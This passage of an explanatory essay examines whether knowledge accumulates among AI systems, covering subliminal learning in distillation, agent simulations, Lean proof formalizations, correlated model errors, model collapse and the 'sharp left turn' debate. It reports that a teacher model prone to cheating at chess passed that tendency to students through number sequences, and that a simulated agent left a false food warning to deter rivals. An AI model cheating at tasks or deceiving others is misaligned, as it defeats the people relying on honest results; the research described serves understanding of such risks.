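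The effect occurs mainly when teacher and student come from the same base model, and a simple example suggests why. Suppose one weight, *w*, affects both the numbers a model writes (3*w*) and its liking for owls (5*w*). The base model has *w* = 1, and the teacher has *w* = 1.2. A student that starts from the base and learns to match the teacher's numbers moves *w* from 1 to 1.2, so its liking for owls rises from 5 to 6, matching the teacher's. In a network of another design, the numbers and the liking for owls might depend on different weights, in which case training on the same numbers would not change the liking for owls.

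Real models have no single owl weight, but Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found a similar mechanism in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. The instruction to love an animal shifts the teacher's internal activity in a particular direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's in nearly the same direction. Removing that direction from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers eliminated nearly all of the effect. Other models represent the same concept with a different direction, so training on the numbers has little effect on them.

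Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attributed it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on to the model. They also found that it largely disappeared when the student's standard opening instructions differed between training and testing. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, corrected the first claim. With 25,800 number sequences, a fully fine-tuned student named cats as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time, compared with 87 per cent for a student with the smallest add-on. But with 500,000 sequences, full fine-tuning also passed on the preference strongly. A small test can therefore miss a trait that would appear in a larger training run.

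Skills can also pass this way, though incompletely. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to count letters in a list of words, then trained a student on the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting letters rose from 27.3 to 59.8 per cent, while the teacher's was 95.2 per cent. In another test, a teacher that always tried to cheat at computer chess wrote number sequences. Students trained on the probabilities it assigned to those sequences tried to cheat in 58.3 per cent of games, compared with 10.9 per cent for the untrained model.

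Developers thus find it hard to control what a student learns through distillation. The student misses part of the skill they want and may acquire traits they don't. Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, found that students sometimes develop preferences similar but not identical to the teacher's. When teacher and student share a base model, checking the training text for bad content is not enough to prevent unwanted traits from transferring. Using a different base gives some protection, but Feng and colleagues still found weak transfer between bases. Text that contains faint traces of the teacher's preference can also pass it on to an unrelated model.

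### Tutors, manuals and apprentices

On-policy distillation resembles a tutor correcting a pupil's own work, except that the feedback covers every word and needn't include reasons. The student model can absorb judgements that nobody has put into words, much as an apprentice bow-maker copies a shape without knowing why it works. People also pick up irrelevant habits from their teachers, but they do so from behaviour they can see or hear, whereas a student model can pick up a preference for owls from lists of numbers its teacher generated.

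Skill files are closer to manuals, and their usefulness also depends on what the reader already knows. But a person who uses a manual often enough stops needing it, while a model with fixed weights doesn't learn from practice and has to read the file again every time unless someone trains it further.

When models cannot merge, a model that learns from another usually ends up less skilled than its teacher, as Henrich's learners do. But developers can always return to the stored teacher, so the losses need not add up over generations unless they train each new model on its predecessor's outputs.

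## Does knowledge accumulate in groups of AI systems?

AI systems can pass on much of what they know, but a group can share knowledge constantly without making progress. Knowledge accumulates in a group if later generations do better than earlier ones because of what they inherited, and better than a single system given the same total effort. A generation may be a new set of models, or just new instances that start without their predecessors' memories.

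To test whether inheritance causes improvement across generations, researchers need a comparison group that inherits nothing. They also need a single system that makes as many attempts as all the generations combined, because a long search can look like accumulation. Suppose each attempt at a problem has a one-in-a-thousand chance of success. Ten generations that make 100 attempts each, and pass on any solution they find, have a 63 per cent chance of solving it. One system that makes 1,000 attempts has the same chance. The tenth generation will usually do better than the first, but only because more attempts have been made. The comparison with a single system is hypothetical for people, because no one can work for ten lifetimes, but a digital mind might be able to.

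Cook, Lu and colleagues made the comparison in *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (2024), using reinforcement learners, which learn by trial and error from rewards. Each generation could watch an agent from the previous one and also explore for itself. When training balanced watching and exploring, the later generations outperformed agents that had the same total experience in a single lifetime. This result meets both conditions, though only for small networks in simple simulated tasks. More recent experiments use language models with fixed weights, so the agents have to pass on what they learn through text.

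### Short lives on a grid

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes a simulated world in which language-model agents live, reproduce and die. The world is a grid of 50 by 50 cells. Each run starts with 20 agents, all controlled by the same 32-billion-weight model from DeepSeek. An agent starts with 50 units of energy, uses some at every step and gains more by moving onto food. It dies when its energy runs out, or after 100 steps at the latest. It can use energy to produce a child, which inherits its personality (scores for traits such as openness and dominance) with small random changes.

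An agent sees only what is nearby, plus a note of at most 250 tokens that it wrote to itself on the previous step. It can send messages to its neighbours and leave "artifacts", named texts of up to 500 tokens that stay in a cell after their author dies. Other agents that come to the cell can read, rewrite, take or destroy them. Many artifacts list the locations of food, and a few set rules or claim territory. One agent left a false warning that food was scarce in the south, reasoning that it would keep competitors away.

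Some artifacts clearly built on earlier ones. In one run, notes about first meetings led to proposals for joint projects, then to a protocol for sharing energy, and finally to a detailed plan that used other agents' maps of food. A run could produce thousands of artifacts, so the researchers used another language model to identify which earlier artifacts had influenced each new one, based on what its author had seen and remembered. They kept only the links to which the model assigned at least 70 per cent confidence, and counted the links from each artifact back to its earliest ancestor.

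They ran eight versions of the world five times each, for up to 3,000 steps. In the core version, food was scarce and the agents had minimal guidance about what to aim for. The table compares it with three of the other versions. The complexity score combines four measures of the text, including its vocabulary and grammar.

| Version | Steps the population lasted | Artifacts per agent | Complexity |
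|---|---|---|---|
| Core | 1,671 | 5.3 | 0.68 |
| Agents cannot read artifacts | 2,251 | 3.3 | 0.60 |
| Instructions encourage creativity | 108 | 9.6 | 0.73 |
| Plentiful food, longer memory | 419 | 3.7 | 0.63 |

Lineages were deepest in the core version, where the longest in each run averaged 175 links. They stayed shallow when agents could not read artifacts. *TerraLingua* concludes that cumulative culture needs readable artifacts, a population that survives, a manageable load on each agent's memory, and a balance between creating things and finding food. With food still scarce, showing agents their last 20 steps instead of only the last one cut the population's average survival to 755 steps.

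The results are good evidence that agents reuse what others leave behind, but not that they do better because of it. Survival is the closest measure of performance here, and populations that could not read artifacts lasted 35 per cent longer than those in the core version. The researchers think this is probably because these agents had less to process. Artifact complexity is a poor measure of performance, since the most complex artifacts came from populations that lasted barely longer than one lifespan and hardly reproduced. Lineage depth depends partly on how long a population survives. With plentiful food, the longest lineages averaged 102 links. These populations had only a quarter as much time as those in the core version, but their lineages grew more than twice as fast per step.

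*TerraLingua* also has no comparison with a single long-lived agent, so it does not establish either part of the test. The design of the world may be part of the reason. Artifacts are only text and cannot change anything on the grid, so no agent can inherit a better tool.

AI systems may be more likely than people to keep what they inherit. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories along chains of writers, reviewers and revisers. AI agents tended to preserve and elaborate what was already there, while people more often removed or transformed it. Readers rated the stories from all-AI chains as more creative, but those stories were also less varied.

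### A strategy that people learned from a machine

Knowledge might also accumulate in a mixed group, where AI systems make discoveries and people preserve them. Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture*, with 1,155 people and a puzzle in which short-sighted choices lead to worse results.

Players made ten moves through a network of 12 positions, and each link they followed gained or lost them points. A player who always took the best immediate reward could collect 200 points a move, or 2,000 in total. A player who first accepted three losses of 50 points could then take seven links worth 400 points each, for a total of 2,650. Players could see only the links leading from their current position, so they could not know in advance that the losses would lead to larger gains.

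The researchers set up 30 populations, each with five generations of eight players. In half of the populations, three members of the first generation were machines trained by reinforcement learning. People and machines both had about five minutes to train, but the machines got through 1,000 networks in that time and the people only six. From the second generation on, each player saw the average scores of five players from the previous generation and chose one to learn from, without knowing whether it was a person or a machine. The player watched the chosen player's moves, copied them, and then tried the same network alone. Every player saw new networks, so memorising a route was no use to the next generation.

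Only one of the 600 people in the all-human populations discovered the winning strategy, and four others learned it from that person. People learned it in all 15 populations that began with machines, and in 9 of these they retained it through the last generation. Selective copying helped, since 87 per cent of learners chose the highest scorer available. By the end, everyone in these populations had learned from a machine, directly or through a chain of other people. About 30 to 50 per cent of the human players in each later generation also wrote that one should accept losses early, so many understood the strategy they copied.

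Brinkmann and colleagues then used a simulation to vary how hard the strategy was to find and to pass on. Each simulated human made ten attempts, with a 1 per cent chance each time of trying the winning kind of strategy. Machines made at least 1,000 attempts, and the least biased machines tried this kind half the time. If, for example, one in a thousand tries at this kind of strategy succeeds, a human has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of discovering it. A total of 400 humans over 20 generations would then have a 4 per cent chance of making the discovery, while five of the least biased machines, with 1,000 attempts each, would have a 92 per cent chance. But in the simulation the discovery died out if it was hard to teach, or if learners could not tell who was doing well.

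The comparison with all-human populations shows that people in the experiment did better because of what they inherited. But they preserved one discovery imperfectly and added nothing to it. Their lead over the all-human populations fell from about 405 points in the first generation that learned from the machines to 229 three generations later. The puzzle left people little to add, because the machines had already found the best strategy. The machines had also practised on far more networks than any person.

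### Thirty thousand theorems in eleven days

Mathematics offers better evidence that AI agents can build on one another's work, because a computer can check each step. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published a proof in 1995. In September 2026 Anthropic released the first complete version that a computer can check, written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. Dozens of agents running one of the company's Claude models produced it in 11 days. The proof has 13 million lines and uses about 29,500 intermediate theorems.

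The agents' first attempts failed because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared graph of theorems. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University group behind the platform, describes it as a single tree of statements, linked by proofs, that people and agents can work on in parallel. Each "card" in the tree contains one statement and, once found, its proof. An agent can rely on a statement that another agent is still trying to prove, and can search plain-language descriptions of the cards to see whether someone has already proved what it needs.

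According to *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, Anthropic's day-by-day record of the run, agents passed one another criticism as well as theorems. Lean can check a proof, but it can't determine whether an unproved statement is true, so other agents usually checked each statement before anyone worked on it. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one). Another agent found a counterexample by computing a case that the first had only argued about.

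People supplied the mathematical argument. The agents followed three mathematicians' simplified account of Wiles's proof. They also used Lean's existing library of mathematics and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects. During the run, people wrote only the one-line statement of the theorem and occasional comments on priorities. The platform had checked each card separately, so the team recompiled the whole tree afterwards and confirmed that it had no gaps or circular arguments. Two independent checking programs also verified the proof.

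Later work in this project succeeded because of earlier work. On the tenth day, one agent finished a step in two hours and sixteen minutes that the team had estimated would take weeks. It could do this mainly because a proof it had written two days earlier already contained the hard part in another form. The failed attempts also suggest that the shared record mattered, but Prove2Me also made Lean run faster, so the record may not be the only reason for the success.

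Nobody gave a single agent the same total effort, about six billion tokens of output, and it is not obvious what that comparison would involve. If an instance could write a million tokens before it had to restart from a summary, one agent would need 6,000 restarts, each relying on notes left by the one before. A single digital mind on a long project is therefore already something like a line of generations. To measure what the group contributes, researchers could compare one such line with many lines that share their results, giving both conditions the same total number of tokens.

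Speed alone cannot show whether knowledge accumulates in groups of AI systems. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that a newer model formalized the same proof in 30 hours, and *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced it with general tools and a shared database. If these were the same run, it used 30,000 agent-hours, whereas fifty agents working for 11 days would have used 13,200. The work finished almost nine times sooner, but it may have taken more than twice as many agent-hours, and the model had also changed.

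A larger project the same autumn depended more on its human directors. Finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups, the structures mathematicians use to describe symmetry. The proof that the list of them is complete runs to about 15,000 pages, written by some 100 mathematicians. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that the agents started from a blueprint drawn from 139 papers and books, and that Lean checked every logical step. The system divided the proof into 108 milestones and about 380 smaller tasks, according to Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026).

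The work exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published record. The most serious was a false claim in a 1986 proof, which had remained in the literature for 40 years. Axiom repaired the proof with a new theorem, which it proved with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two specialists in the field, using theory that Solomon had published in 1976. The agents had inherited the mistake along with the knowledge, and translating the argument into a form that a machine could check revealed it.

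A team led from Tsinghua University had already formalized four of the theorems that the classification depends on. Han (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, reports that the team's system keeps a map of the proof that also records failed approaches, so that agents do not repeat them. The longest chain of results in the map is 458 levels deep. Each link is a logical dependency, so the chain is much firmer evidence of building on earlier work than a lineage in *TerraLingua*. Running independent tasks in parallel made the system 4.2 times as fast, but the group did not necessarily do more with the same effort.

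All these projects had features that help groups of agents. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat one another as tools, with well-defined requests and results, but stumble when they have to deal with one another as long-lived peers with their own goals. A theorem is about as well defined as a request can be, and a proof checker can verify the answer. Few other fields divide so neatly into such requests, so success in formal mathematics is weak evidence about how well agents would accumulate knowledge of, say, medicine or farming.

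### Are large models a cultural technology?

Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans argue in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) that people should think of large models mainly as technologies like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, rather than as intelligent agents. These technologies all let people use information that others have gathered. Farrell and his colleagues think a large model does this by organising an enormous body of human writing and making it available in a new form.

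If models did nothing more than this, groups of them could not accumulate knowledge the way people have. They would spread what people already knew, perhaps very efficiently, but add nothing to it.

The Fermat project fits the view well. The agents translated Wiles's 31-year-old proof into a stricter language, and Anthropic says the novelty lay in the verification. Kevin Buzzard, the mathematician with a five-year grant to do the same job, said that we learn nothing about mathematics from the result, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. The classification of finite simple groups fits almost as well, except for the new theorem, which two human experts helped with.

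Work on the Riemann hypothesis is an exception. The hypothesis states that all the important "zeros" of a certain function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, lie on a single line. Mathematicians had proved that at least 41.6 per cent of them do. ZenML's *Multi-Agent AI System for Advanced Mathematical Research and Proof Generation* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude raised this figure to 67.2 per cent. It coordinated 60 subagents, which divided themselves into roles such as proposing ideas, checking them and writing the paper. They ran thousands of numerical checks and produced both an ordinary proof of the new bound and one in Lean.

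No library contained the 67.2 per cent result, so Claude cannot have been passing it on. Someone who holds the cultural-technology view could reply that Claude recombined methods that mathematicians had already published. It may well have done so, but people also make most of their discoveries by recombining what they have learned. A bow-maker who combines one neighbour's design with another's plait still ends up with a better bow. If recombination counts as accumulation in people, it should also count in AI systems.

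The view is still right about where the models' knowledge comes from. The agents that improved the bound had learned their number theory from human writing, much as every mathematician does. The comparison with print and markets may also be right about how large models change society, and no theorem can test that comparison. But the 2026 results refute the idea that large models can only organise and transmit what people already know, because they show that models can add to that knowledge, at least in mathematics.

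## When does faster transmission fail to produce more knowledge?

A group that shares everything instantly learns nothing new unless some of its members have new ideas. The ideas also have to differ from one another, and the group needs a way to tell good ones from bad. Faster transmission spreads the results, but it can reduce variety if everyone drops their own attempt and copies whoever is ahead.

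### A thousand perfect copies

Henrich's formula gives a rough idea of how much a population could gain from exact copying and lose from sameness. The change in average skill per generation is −*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*), where *α* is the copying loss, *β* is the spread of learners' results and *N* is the effective number of learners. The table is only an illustration, since nobody has measured *α* or *β* for digital minds.

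| Population | Change in skill per generation |
|---|---|
| 1,000 independent learners, *α*/*β* = 7 | +0.49*β* |
| 1,000 independent learners, no copying loss | +7.49*β* |
| Copies worth only ten independent learners, no copying loss | +2.88*β* |

Removing the copying loss adds 7*β* to the rate of improvement, and the overlap between copies subtracts 4.6*β*. The copies still improve about six times as fast as the first population, so in this formula even this much overlap does not cancel the advantage of exact copying.

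That result assumes that *β* is as large for copies as for people, which is doubtful. *Model 9*, a tutorial on simulating Henrich's model, distinguishes mistakes in copying, which always lower skill, from experiments, guesses and inferences, which sometimes raise it. Exact copying removes the mistakes, but the useful variation remains only if the copies then try different things. If they experimented so similarly that *β* fell to a sixth of the human value, they would improve no faster than the people in the first row.

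The formula also treats skill as a single score, so it can't represent a population that is stuck on an inferior design. It assumes that learners always recognise the best performer. And it counts generations rather than years, which understates the advantage of digital minds if a new generation of copies takes only an afternoon.

### Nine models, two votes

Researchers can estimate how many independent opinions a group of models is worth. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, used the formula

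*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*),

where *k* is the number of models and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, *φ* is 0 and nine models are worth nine. If they always fail together, *φ* is 1 and nine are worth one.

Kohli gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, such as whether it follows from it or contradicts it. The right answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The correlation between the models was 0.391, so the nine were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent voters. At the same correlation, a thousand models would be equivalent to only 2.6. Human annotators scored between 4.0 and 5.8 on the same measure across three sets of questions. The method probably explains part of that gap, because a mistake that most people shared would have counted as the right answer.

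Other tests also find shared errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' forecasts on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By Kohli's formula, the three models together are worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people, but that range comes from earlier research, so different questions may explain some of the gap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models agree more often when they are wrong. If that continues, models will become less varied as they improve.

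The evidence on open-ended questions is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) had 25 models answer requests such as "Write a metaphor about time" 50 times each. On a scale where 1 means the same, answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. However, the study compared these with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which are bound to look different. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs also passed the original study's main threshold of 0.8. The original pairs passed it two to three times as often, so some extra similarity remains. In the second study's own test, 80.5 per cent of 750 metaphors compared time to a river. Neither study collected human answers, so we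 don't know how many people would also have chosen a river.

Shared errors do more harm when a group has to vote than when it can check its answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, so the vote missed correct answers that were available within the group.

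A group that can recognise a right answer fails only when every member fails. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that 67 models all failed on 5.2 per cent of the problems in a mathematics test. This was about 2.5 times the rate that the correlations between pairs of models would predict, but at least one model could still solve each of the other 94.8 per cent. Henrich's formula also depends on the best learner rather than the average one. Kohli's figure of two voters is therefore probably too low an estimate of *N* in fields where a group can test its ideas.

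None of these studies measured exact copies working on long projects. Copies of one model presumably overlap more than models from different companies, but they may still diverge if each reads different material or starts from a different part of the problem.

### Groups that settle too early

Even group members who start out different can become alike by watching one another. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) had groups of six people develop a virtual remedy for a virus by combining ingredients three at a time. The best combinations unlocked new ingredients along two separate lines. After three steps on a line, players could go further only by combining discoveries from both lines.

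In half of the experiment, all six players saw one another's remedies after every trial. In the other half, the players worked in three pairs, with occasional visits between pairs. None of the fully connected groups completed three steps on both lines, while 58.3 per cent of the partly connected groups did. The fully connected groups were ahead at first, but on average they found their best remedy after only 35 of the 72 trials. By then, everyone was working on the same line, and anyone who switched to the other would have scored lower for a while.

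Dense connections can help. Derex and Boyd discuss an experiment by Mason and Watts in which better-connected groups performed better. Participants could jump to any point on the map they were searching, so a group stuck in a poor spot could escape with one lucky move. Real technologies seldom allow such jumps, because each invention depends on earlier ones. *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (2016) adds that the result depends on how people copy, and that well-connected groups do better when members copy the most common solution among their contacts. In the simulation in *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links reduced the number of different traits but always raised the level of the most advanced one.

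AI agents can also settle on a solution too early. *Social Network Structure Shapes Innovation* (2022) tested reinforcement learners on a task modelled on Derex and Boyd's. Partly connected groups again did better than fully connected ones. *Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (2024) found that groups of language-model agents did best at an open-ended crafting task when their connections changed over time.

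Adding agents to a group may add little variety to its ideas. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2026), groups of agents discussed and wrote research proposals on 20 topics. A score estimating the number of distinct ideas in a set of proposals rose only from about 3.1 with three agents per group to about 3.3 with seven.

Copies that average their weights at every training step are an extreme case of a fully connected group. Each sees different data, but none can develop separately for more than one step. This makes them very efficient at learning from a fixed collection of text, which already contains what there is to learn, but it could be a poor way to search for something nobody has written down.

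### Keeping minds different, and what it costs

The simplest remedy is to divide a population into groups that meet only sometimes. Derex, Perreault and Boyd (2018), in *Divide and conquer*, simulated this and found that populations with an intermediate amount of separation accumulated the most culture. Separated groups explored more designs, but small groups made copying errors and could not keep their most complex tools.

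Digital minds would largely avoid that problem, since exact copying preserves a skill even in a small, isolated group. They could split into more groups than people can and stay apart for longer. Exact copying may therefore be useful partly because it lets groups work apart without losing skills. The groups would still duplicate some work and benefit more slowly from one another's discoveries.

Another remedy is to take breaks from sharing. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018), in *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, asked groups of three people to find the shortest route through 25 cities, with 17 rounds to improve it. People who saw one another's routes every round found the best route in 33.3 per cent of trials. People who never saw them found it in 44.1 per cent, but their average route was worse. People who saw them every third round found it in 48.3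 per cent, and their average route was about as good as the first group's.

Bernstein and colleagues also tested a button that reloaded a person's own best route, much as a digital mind might return to a saved state. The button improved the average route but made people explore less. With it, groups that shared every third round found the best route in only 39.3 per cent of trials, about the same as the other groups. Restoring the best version so far may have a similar effect on digital minds, unless their operators start some copies from worse versions.

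Developers can also train models differently, but each additional base model requires another full training run, and networks with different starting points are hard to merge. Using models from different companies may not help much. On a mix of tests, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. Companies would probably need substantially different data or methods to get much more variety.

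Changing the instructions takes far fewer resources, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that it reliably made answers more varied by their measure. Making output more random also increases variety, but Chen and colleagues found that it made the quality of the proposals less predictable. Their agents produced more varied ideas when they wrote separately before talking. Dividing agents into subgroups increased variety for some models but seemed to reduce it for one reasoning model. All these methods produce more bad ideas as well as more good ones, so they are useful only if somebody has the resources to test the results.

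### Training on what earlier models wrote

Variety can also disappear over generations. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. The later models first stopped reproducing rare material and eventually wrote nonsense. By the ninth generation, a passage that began with medieval church towers had turned into a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

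Sampling alone can cause some of this loss. Suppose an idea appears in one of every 1,000 texts that a model writes, and the next model trains on 1,000 of those texts. There is a 37 per cent chance that none of them contains the idea (0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times). If the next model never learns it, no later model can recover it from that model's output. A larger training set is more likely to include the idea but can still miss rarer ones. Models also make systematic errors, which become training data for the next model. Copying a model's weights loses no ideas to sampling and adds no new errors.

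Keeping the original data prevents much of the damage, because every generation can relearn what the previous one lost. When Shumailov's team kept a random tenth of the original text in each generation's training data, performance fell much less. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) found that errors kept growing when each generation's output replaced the earlier data, but levelled off when the new output was added to the original data.

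Checking helps differently, by adding information the model did not have. If a model writes 100 proofs and a proof checker accepts three, a model trained on those three learns which attempts worked. But checking alone does not protect variety, because the accepted proofs may all use the same method.

More recent work suggests that training on model output is often useful. Marek and colleagues used a model's own writing to prevent it from forgetting, and developers regularly distil strong models into weaker ones. But most of these cases involve a single round of training, with a good teacher or selected examples. They don't test the more dangerous case, where training on model output continues for many generations and nobody keeps the original text or checks the output.

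### Fields with fast tests and fields without

Sharing results faster does not speed up experiments that take a long time to run. A plant breeder may get only one or two harvests a year, and a doctor who wants to know whether a treatment prevents strokes over ten years has to wait ten years. Programmers, by contrast, can run many tests on new code within minutes, and the agent teams that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 could build on one another's theorems safely because a computer checked every proof.

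Many fields have quick tests that are only loosely related to what people care about. A legal argument may score well with a panel of models and then fail in court. If test scores and true quality both follow bell curves and have a correlation of *r*, choosing the highest scorer gives only *r* times the gain from a perfect test. With a correlation of 0.2, the best-scoring idea out of 1,000 is on average about 0.65 standard deviations better than a typical one. With a perfect test, the best of only three ideas is on average 0.85 standard deviations better, so improving the test can help far more than adding hundreds of copies.

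Amdahl's law describes a related limit. Sotala gives it as

speed-up = 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*),

where *f* is the share of the work that can run in parallel and *n* is the number of processors, or in this case minds. Suppose a project would take one mind 100 weeks, including ten weeks of experiments that each depend on the result of the one before. With 1,000 minds, the other 90 weeks of work take 0.09 weeks and the whole project takes 10.09, so it runs 9.9 times as fast. A million minds would still need just over ten weeks. The law assumes that dividing the work costs nothing. Better transmission can bring a real group closer to this limit but can't take it any further.

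Sotala also mentions John Gustafson's qualification that people with more processors often take on bigger problems. In those ten weeks, the 1,000 minds might study 1,000 drugs instead of one. They would learn much more, provided they had 1,000 times the laboratory space.

Hardware is also scarce, because running copies, training new models and simulating experiments compete for the same computers. In Henrich's formula, cutting the effective number of learners from 10,000 to 5,000 lowers the gain per generation by only 0.69*β*, so an owner might do better to run half as many copies and use the remaining computing power for tests. Sotala considers the possibility that digital researchers design faster computers, run on them, and then design the next generation even sooner. The time it takes to build the machines could still slow this process.

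### Secret weights

Owners can keep weights secret and forbid rivals to train on their models' outputs, preventing transmission that would be technically easy. A discovery might reach every copy inside a company within minutes but take years to reach anyone else.

Suppose ten companies each have the equivalent of 100 independent learners. In Henrich's formula, each company gains 2.3*β* less per generation than it would if all 1,000 learned from one another. Secrecy might offset some of this loss by leading companies to try different approaches, as separation did for Derex and Boyd's players. Models from different companies share errors, which suggests that secrecy has not produced much variety so far, though quite different research programmes could still produce models that give the same wrong answers.

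More openness might also reduce the number of discoveries. If rivals could copy every improvement immediately, a company would have less reason to pay for one. Similarly, agents that refined a behaviour in Miu and colleagues' tournament often did not benefit from doing so. Publishing old models while keeping new ones secret is a compromise that delays the spread of knowledge but gives its owner time to profit from it.

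### Could the culture of digital minds drift?

Robin Hanson argues in *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds* that a culture can get worse while its technology improves. One person can adopt a better tool, but cannot alone change what a society admires or how many children people expect to have. Hanson therefore thinks such norms improve mainly when cultures with better norms outlast others. Compared with a few centuries ago, cultures now change their norms faster, differ less from one another and face weaker selection. He thinks it plausible, though not obvious, that this has let norms drift in harmful directions, and gives falling fertility as one result.

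Human-like digital minds would also take their norms from a culture, so those norms could drift too. Hanson expects selection among digital minds to be stronger, because cheap copying could push their wages down to subsistence level, where a group with bad norms might not survive. He is less sure how varied their cultures would be. Easy communication would make them more alike, but different groups might handle the change from humans to digital minds differently. Everything would happen faster, but he sees no reason for their norms to change at a very different rate relative to everything else. He also worries that people may control digital minds too tightly for them to form separate cultures, and counts this as a drawback of AI safety efforts. On balance, he thinks digital minds might reduce the problem.

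The argument is speculative, and much of it depends on how closely digital minds would resemble people. Developers already try to set the norms of their AI systems in training, so a few companies could change the norms of millions of copies at once. That would leave even less variety than Hanson supposes, but it would also make mistakes easier to correct.

One possible reply to Hanson is that people could restart minds saved before a harmful change. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* does not discuss Hanson's argument, but it describes how a civilisation could preserve whole minds and ask for their judgement later. Digital error correction would make accidental changes to the preserved minds extremely unlikely.

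People often change their norms deliberately and approve of the result, and a society that likes its new norms has no reason to restore the old ones. This worries Hanson more than copying errors do. A preserved mind could give an outside opinion, but its disapproval would not prove that the change was harmful. Someone from 1700 would object to much that most people now consider progress. Saved states make it possible to undo a change in norms, but learning whether to undo it could still take generations and require several different cultures to compare.

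## Should digital minds be expected to repeat the human jump?

Humans gained their advantage over other animals very quickly by evolutionary standards, and some AI safety researchers expect AI systems to make a similar leap. In one version, the "sharp left turn", an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general while its goals drift away from human values. Quintin Pope's 2023 essay argues that human history is no reason to expect this. The essay won a $50,000 first prize from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, and drew detailed objections.

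### Learning that dies with the learner

An animal's brain adjusts itself billions of times as the animal learns. When the animal dies, Pope says, all of that learning disappears, and the species keeps only a slight change in which genes are common. People pass on part of what they learned before they die. Human brains had been improving smoothly for a long time, but in Pope's account this mattered little until culture let learning accumulate across generations. Pope sees no need for another cause to explain the sudden human rise.

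The essay supports this with a short calculation:

1. Twenty years is about 631 million seconds. At two updates a second, a brain makes about 1.26 billion updates in a generation.
2. If one part in 10,000 of what people learn survives them, that leaves about 126,000 updates.
3. Genetic evolution makes one update per generation, so culture is about 126,000 times as fast. Pope rounds this to 100,000.

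The multiplication is right, but it treats one brain update and one generation of selection as comparable. Pope thinks a brain update is probably worth more, because brains learn by a better method. However, a generation of selection tests thousands of whole animals, while a child may learn nothing in half a second. If a generation of selection were worth 1,000 brain updates, culture would be only 126 times as fast.

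The surviving share is also a guess, and it does not separate new knowledge from old. At Zheng and Meister's rate of 10 bits a second, a person takes in about 6.3 billion bits in 20 years. A ten-thousandth of that is slightly more than a 100,000-word book contains. Few foragers can have added that much to their group's knowledge, since their parents already knew most of what they learned as children, such as how to soften a caribou hide. If only one part in ten million were both new and lasting, culture would again be 126 times as fast as genetic evolution. With both changes, one person's contribution would be slower than genetic evolution, though 1,000 people who each added something different would restore the factor of 126.

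The calculation therefore makes a large gap plausible but does not measure it. Perreault's comparison of geographic ranges, which does not depend on counting updates, gave a factor of about 300.

A reader commenting on Pope's essay raised a different problem. Humans seem to have jumped at least twice, first when they outpaced other human-like species and again when farming societies outpaced foragers. Foragers already had culture, so its arrival cannot explain the second jump. Henrich's model offers one possible explanation, because farming could feed more people, which meant more learners.

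### How much waste is left in AI training?

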